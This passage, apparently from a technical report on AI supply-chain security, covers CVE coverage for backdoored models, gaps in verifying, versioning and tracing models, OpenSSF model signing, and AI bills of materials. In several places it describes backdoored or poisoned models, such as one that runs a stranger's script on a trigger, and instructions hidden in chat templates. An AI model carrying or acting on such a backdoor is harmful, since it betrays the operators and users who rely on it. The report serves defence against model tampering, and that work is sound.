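The CVEs in the earlier cases all identify faults in the software around a model, such as the loaders in PyTorch and Transformers. The CVE programme does not exclude AI. Its operating rules tell the organisations that issue CVEs not to decide a case solely by the type of technology, and mention artificial intelligence as an example. A deliberate backdoor can also receive a CVE. CVE-2024-3094 covers malicious code that an attacker hid in xz, a widely used compression tool, after about two years of winning the maintainers' trust.

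A CVE record for a backdoored model would be hard to fill out. CVE records list affected versions and, where possible, a fixed one. The hash of a Hugging Face revision would identify the original model's version, but derived copies have other names, owners and hashes, and no scanner can determine from a copy's weights that it belongs on the list. Developers also can't yet confirm that a backdoor has been removed, so they couldn't reliably list a fixed version.

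It can also be unclear whether a model's bad behaviour is a vulnerability. Running a stranger's script after a trigger is clearly a security flaw, but a model that prefers one aircraft manufacturer may have been poisoned or may have picked up the preference from honest reviews. A model that runs such scripts may be better recorded in a database of malicious packages, like the one that lists the poisoned LiteLLM releases, than in the CVE list, because the right response is to stop using the file.

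### Four gaps, and whether ordinary software has them too

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems lack four properties that ordinary software supply chains provide. Their account of AI is convincing, but the cases in this report show that ordinary supply chains provide those properties less reliably than they suggest.

A file is verifiable if an outsider can check that it is what its producer claims. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the source code again, and a different result reveals tampering. Training the same model twice produces different weights anyway, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a training cluster and produces a backdoored model with a valid record of its origin. No outsider could expose this by repeating the training. Many ordinary software projects also lack reproducible builds, but their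 developers could create them with enough work, whereas making a large training run reproducible is not practical today. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using hashes to check the repeatable steps, such as data preparation and quantization, so that users have to trust only the training itself.

Versioning lets an operator record a working combination of parts and restore it later. For open weights, pinning a revision works about as well as locking a package version. But an adapter, a small file of extra weights trained for one exact base model, may behave unpredictably on any other, and no installer checks that the two match. GPT-4 is offered as an online service, and when its accuracy on one test of identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, customers could not return to the older model. Ordinary software has similar problems, since any online service can change without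 its customers' consent, and vLLM's users could not tell from the label "OpenCV 4.13" which FFmpeg they had.

Observability is an operator's ability to notice a change in behaviour and trace it to its cause. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine an assistant that searches a company's documents and starts giving worse answers in the same two weeks that engineers rebuild the search index, tighten a filter and edit the prompt. The system reports no errors, and its response times are normal. Ordinary software, they say, fails visibly. That is often true when a function is missing, but LiteLLM 1.82.7 stole passwords without crashing anything, and a server with a vulnerable decoder still decodes videos correctly. The difference is one of degree. Engineers can usually write down a program's correct output and test for it automatically, which is harder for a conversation.

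Traceability means being able to list everything that went into a component and everything made from it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. Its researchers recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software linked the dataset to those models. Cesarano and Monperrus measured thousands of dependencies in the software in their reference stack, which makes it hard to accept their claim that this gap exists partly because each ordinary program has a single parent while a merged model has several. Bundling hides ancestry in ordinary software too, but an engineer who suspects that a program contains an old FFmpeg can look for its code in the compiled file. There is no equally dependable way to look for a dataset in a model's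 weights.

### How model signing works

A signature can at least settle who published a model and whether anyone has changed it since. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of a tool for this, called Model Signing, in April 2025. It works as follows:

1. The tool computes a hash of each file in the model's folder, including the tokenizer and configuration files.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
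3. The publisher signs the manifest, either with a private key of their own or through Sigstore, a free service that ties a short-lived key to an account and records the signature in a public log.
4. The publisher distributes the signature as a small separate file alongside the model.
5. The user's copy of the tool checks that the signature comes from the expected publisher, computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.

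If anyone has altered a file, its hash no longer matches and the check fails. Covering the whole folder is useful because attackers have put malicious code in configuration files and hidden instructions in chat templates without changing the weights. Signing would also have helped after the break-in at Hugging Face, since users could have checked signed models without relying on the company's logs.

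A valid signature shows who released the files and that they are unchanged, but not that the model behaves well. If the training data was poisoned, the developer unknowingly signs a model that contains the backdoor. The account that uploaded a trojan to Hugging Face could also have given its files a valid signature. As with signed packages, users have to decide beforehand whose signature they expect. Quantizing a model changes its hashes, so the original signature no longer applies, and whoever made the smaller copy has to sign it.

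A signed record of the training process would provide more assurance than a signed file. The frameworks SLSA and in-toto let a build system record the steps it carried out. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that for models, these frameworks only move trust from the file to whoever signs the record, because an attacker who controls the training machines can also produce valid records.

### What a bill of materials for AI records

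The two main SBOM formats both cover models. CycloneDX added a section for them in 2023, and SPDX added separate profiles for AI systems and datasets in 2024. A developer can record a model's name, version, supplier, licence and file hashes, as in any SBOM, along with the type of model, the data used to train and test it, its performance results and its known limitations.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) recommends both signatures and bills of materials to protect packaged models against tampering. NVIDIA, a prominent adopter of signing, began signing the models in its NGC catalogue with OpenSSF's method in 2025. It is unclear how many other publishers had followed by late 2026, or how many supply a bill of materials with their models. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that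 information about the origin of models on Hugging Face was widely incomplete and that publishers rarely signed it.

After a backdoor is discovered, the most useful entry would be the one listing the model's parents. If every developer recorded them, an operator could search for the poisoned model's name and find all its descendants in use. Cesarano and Monperrus object that present documents describe one component at a time and don't link up across organisations. The search misses a model if any entry between it and the poisoned one is missing, so a company that runs a quantized copy of a merged model depends on at least two other people having recorded what they used. People who publish malicious models on purpose will leave the entry blank or name a reputable model. The developer of a fine-tuned model could prevent false naming by recording the parent's hash and keeping a signed copy of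 the parent, so that others could check the claim by comparing the two models.
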